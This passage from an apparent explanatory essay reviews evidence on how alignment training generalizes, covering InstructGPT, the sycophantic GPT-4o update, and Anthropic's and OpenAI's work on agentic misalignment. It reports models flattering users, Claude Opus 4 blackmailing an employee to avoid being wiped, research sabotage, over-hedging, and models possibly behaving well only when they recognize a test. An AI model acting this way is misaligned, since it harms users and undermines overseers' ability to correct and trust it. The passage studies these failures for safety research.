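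InstructGPT could still follow instructions in some of those languages. When a French prompt asked for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 produced more requests for stories. InstructGPT could also answer questions about code, which were also rare in the tuning data. These examples are only anecdotes, because Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate the ability and didn't measure it. They also noticed that the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages, and GPT-3 could already do such tasks with more careful prompting. The later experiment with English DPO and toxic text in 17 languages is much better evidence of transfer between languages.

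InstructGPT seems to have learned to follow instructions more than it learned any particular value. When instructed to be respectful, it produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it did no better than GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. By design, contractors prioritized helpfulness when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

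Ouyang and colleagues measured two smaller shifts. They split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models were 69.6 per cent accurate on the new group and 72.4 per cent accurate on the groups used in training. On prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 instead of InstructGPT, the results hardly changed, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. Both shifts are mild, since the contractors came from the same vendors and worked for the same company.

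The errors that Ouyang and colleagues list don't all have the same cause. When a prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few questions with false premises. But InstructGPT could follow instructions in French even though French prompts were scarce too, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation. A habit of going along with the prompt helps with a request in French, because it calls for the same behaviour as a request in English. The same habit hurts when a question has a false premise, because the question looks ordinary but the model should reject the premise.

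InstructGPT also hedged too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues blame their instructions to contractors, which said to reward epistemic humility, a preference the reward model probably picked up. If so, the model learned the preference well but applied it too widely. InstructGPT also did worse when a prompt combined several constraints, such as a request for ten films from the 1930s set in France. About 26 per cent of the reward model's annotated training prompts contained an explicit constraint, so constraints were common in that data, though combinations of them may have been rarer.

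Tuning also damaged some existing abilities. PPO on customers' prompts lowered scores on reading comprehension tests and on translation from French to English. A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model greatly reduced reward and never fully restored the reading scores. This may be because the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, so it does little to preserve the model's behaviour on other prompts. Mixing in updates on pretraining text worked better, but the final model still scored below GPT-3 on translation, even though it could now follow instructions in French.

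One comparison favours training on the inputs that users send. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. On customers' prompts, contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to the FLAN model's 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model's 79 per cent. About 57 per cent of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while the public collections concentrate on tasks that are easy to score automatically. The training methods also differed, since InstructGPT had reinforcement learning and the FLAN and T0 models had only supervised training. But the FLAN and T0 models also did slightly worse than GPT-3 with only supervised training on the contractors' demonstrations, so the choice of data mattered even without reinforcement learning.

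### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began a full rollback the next day.

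The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably also encouraged sycophancy.

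Changes that pass tests separately can fail when combined. Suppose, as an invented example, that a candid reply starts with a reward 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. The candid reply is still ahead by 0.2 after any two changes, but the flattering reply is ahead by 0.2 after all three. If the reference model gives both replies equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy gives the candid reply 7.4 times as often as the flattering one after two changes, and the ratio is reversed after three.

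Before release, the combined update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of its behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

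In the terms used for preference data, the main problem was probably a changed standard rather than unfamiliar prompts. The reward measured what users approved of in the moment, while OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. OpenAI ran the user trial in ChatGPT itself, so the prompts came from the same source as those the model would face after release. But it judged the trial by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which is much the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in a trial too. A guarantee like Im and Li's would only have confirmed that the model had learned what users rewarded.

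The prompts had also been changing. OpenAI wrote afterwards that it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Flattery matters more in those conversations than in requests for code. OpenAI has not shown that this change made the model more sycophantic, but the change helps explain why tests designed around earlier uses could miss the harm. The company added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

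### From chat to autonomous tasks

Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved unethically when the task format changed. In tests of what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, a model works on its own with tools such as email and finds an unethical way to pursue its goal. In one fictional scenario, the model learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials, according to *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter of Anthropic's two accounts of its attempts to fix the problem.

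*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training was ordinary RLHF on chat conversations without tool use. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it was not enough for autonomous work. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly failed to affect misaligned behaviour in autonomous work, rather than accidentally rewarding it. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of its alignment training on a smaller model, the rate of misaligned actions fell slightly, then levelled off early in the run. If the training had been rewarding these actions, the rate should have risen.

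Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. It may treat a test as the opening of a dramatic story and act as an AI in such a story might. Similarly, in Im and Li's last-layer theory, the model keeps the reference model's behaviour on prompts unrelated to the training data. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, though it often misbehaved under its own name too. Some of the safety training's effect therefore seems to depend on the model acting as the character called Claude.

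### Training on the test, or on advice

The obvious remedy was to train on situations like the test. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of honeypots, scenarios that give the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They sampled Claude's responses and kept those in which it didn't take the bait. In another dataset, the user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Both kinds of data went into supervised tuning of Claude Sonnet 4, with these average rates of misaligned action on three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime):

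| Supervised training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, good actions only | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| Honeypots, with reasoning about ethics | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | about 3 million | 19% |
| Advice, full version | 3 million | 0–1% |

The second row is the most surprising because most of the misbehaviour remained even though every training example showed the right action in a situation very like the test. This near-distribution failure in a production model supports Im and Li's point that the familiar case is still unsolved. To get the better responses, Kutasov and colleagues sampled with an added system prompt that stressed, for example, honesty or respect for rules, and removed it before training. Claude then tended to explain its values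 instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave.

The quality of the responses mattered more on these tests than how closely the training prompts resembled the test prompts. As a final step, Claude rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without this rewrite, the advice data worked about as poorly as the simplest honeypot data. With it, 3 million tokens of advice did as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice teaches ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. That is plausible, but the rewrite could also have improved the answers in other ways.

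In a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour, training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score of the models compared. The released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. These two models also differ in other ways, so the experimental comparison is stronger evidence.

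A test also stops measuring out-of-distribution generalization once a model has trained on data like it. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment tests. Haiku 4.5 trained on honeypots built to resemble those tests, so its score is in-distribution evidence. The scores of later models are more informative, because Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that trained on such data.

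Anthropic's preference model, which scores responses during RLHF, also performed poorly on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they chose training responses by its scores than when they chose them by whether Claude took the bait. They believe its scores were a poor guide to proper behaviour in these situations. Unlike the reward models that learned harmful preferences from deliberately harmful labels, this one seems to have been unreliable simply because the setting was new. A developer who used it to score a policy on autonomous tasks might reinforce the wrong actions.

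Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to reinforcement learning chat environments that contained harmful requests. They left the user's messages unchanged, and the model never needed the tools. Its scores on the honeypot tests still improved faster than with the plain chat environments alone, by a small but significant amount. Some of the gap between chat and autonomous work may therefore come from the context around a request.

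### Documents about good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on text that contains no demonstrations for the model to copy. In this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained a base model on generated documents that resemble its pretraining text. Some of the documents discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AIs behaving admirably. The researchers then did supervised fine-tuning on ordinary chat transcripts. With a large set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. These rates are not comparable with those in the table, which are averages of three tests on a different model.

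Kutasov and colleagues also started reinforcement learning from four versions of a smaller model, three of which had trained on the documents. The versions better aligned at the start stayed better aligned throughout. But the models did not fully take on the character that the documents described. They answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this difference was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

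OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a similar experiment that had much less success. It involved three training runs on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One run included about 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that choose an aligned action. Another used documents about AIs that choose a misaligned action, and the third used neither. All three models then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

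On multiple-choice questions similar to the training documents, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs did best and the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs did worst, as expected. On most chat tests, which were less similar to the documents, these two models did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set. On autonomous tasks, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have mattered more than whether the AIs in them behaved well.

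Blackmail was one of the few tests on which the two kinds of document had clearly different effects, and aligned documents gave the better result. Anthropic's drop from 65 to 19 per cent was also measured on blackmail, so it may overstate how much such documents help in general. But Kutasov and colleagues also found improvements on every measure in a lightweight version of their broader audit.

Neither the amount of text nor the presence of reasons obviously explains the different results. Anthropic saw clear effects from as little as 14 million tokens of stories, and OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative. The results may differ because Anthropic's documents were about Claude's own character, or because Anthropic followed them with training on harmless behaviour in the reinforcement learning experiment. Giving both sets of documents to the same model, with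 the same later training, would help to test these explanations.

### How far developers trust their own results

Kutasov et al. don't claim to have solved the problem, and their colleagues still consider it a general one. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it comes from a team that investigates Claude's failures, and it was published seven months after the results with advice and documents. Some fixes do generalize. Anthropic has reported on AI agents that searched for ways to reduce ten alignment failures. The agents' best method against deception improved scores on safety benchmarks, kept the model safer in a separate audit with longer conversations, and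 worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

None of these studies isolates preference fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues got their clearest results from supervised fine-tuning and synthetic documents, although they say the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's document experiment used no preference data, and the GPT-4o update changed several parts of training at once. The two companies' reports are therefore better evidence about how alignment training as a whole generalizes than about whether, for example, DPO generalizes worse than PPO.

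The model may also be able to tell the tests from deployment. Barzdukas and colleagues point to extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish artificial evaluations from real use. A model that recognizes a honeypot might behave well there and badly elsewhere, so a blackmail rate of zero could partly reflect the model recognizing the test. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so those models couldn't have read about them, but they could still notice that a situation looks staged. OpenAI did not control for this in its document experiment either, and lists it as a question for future work.
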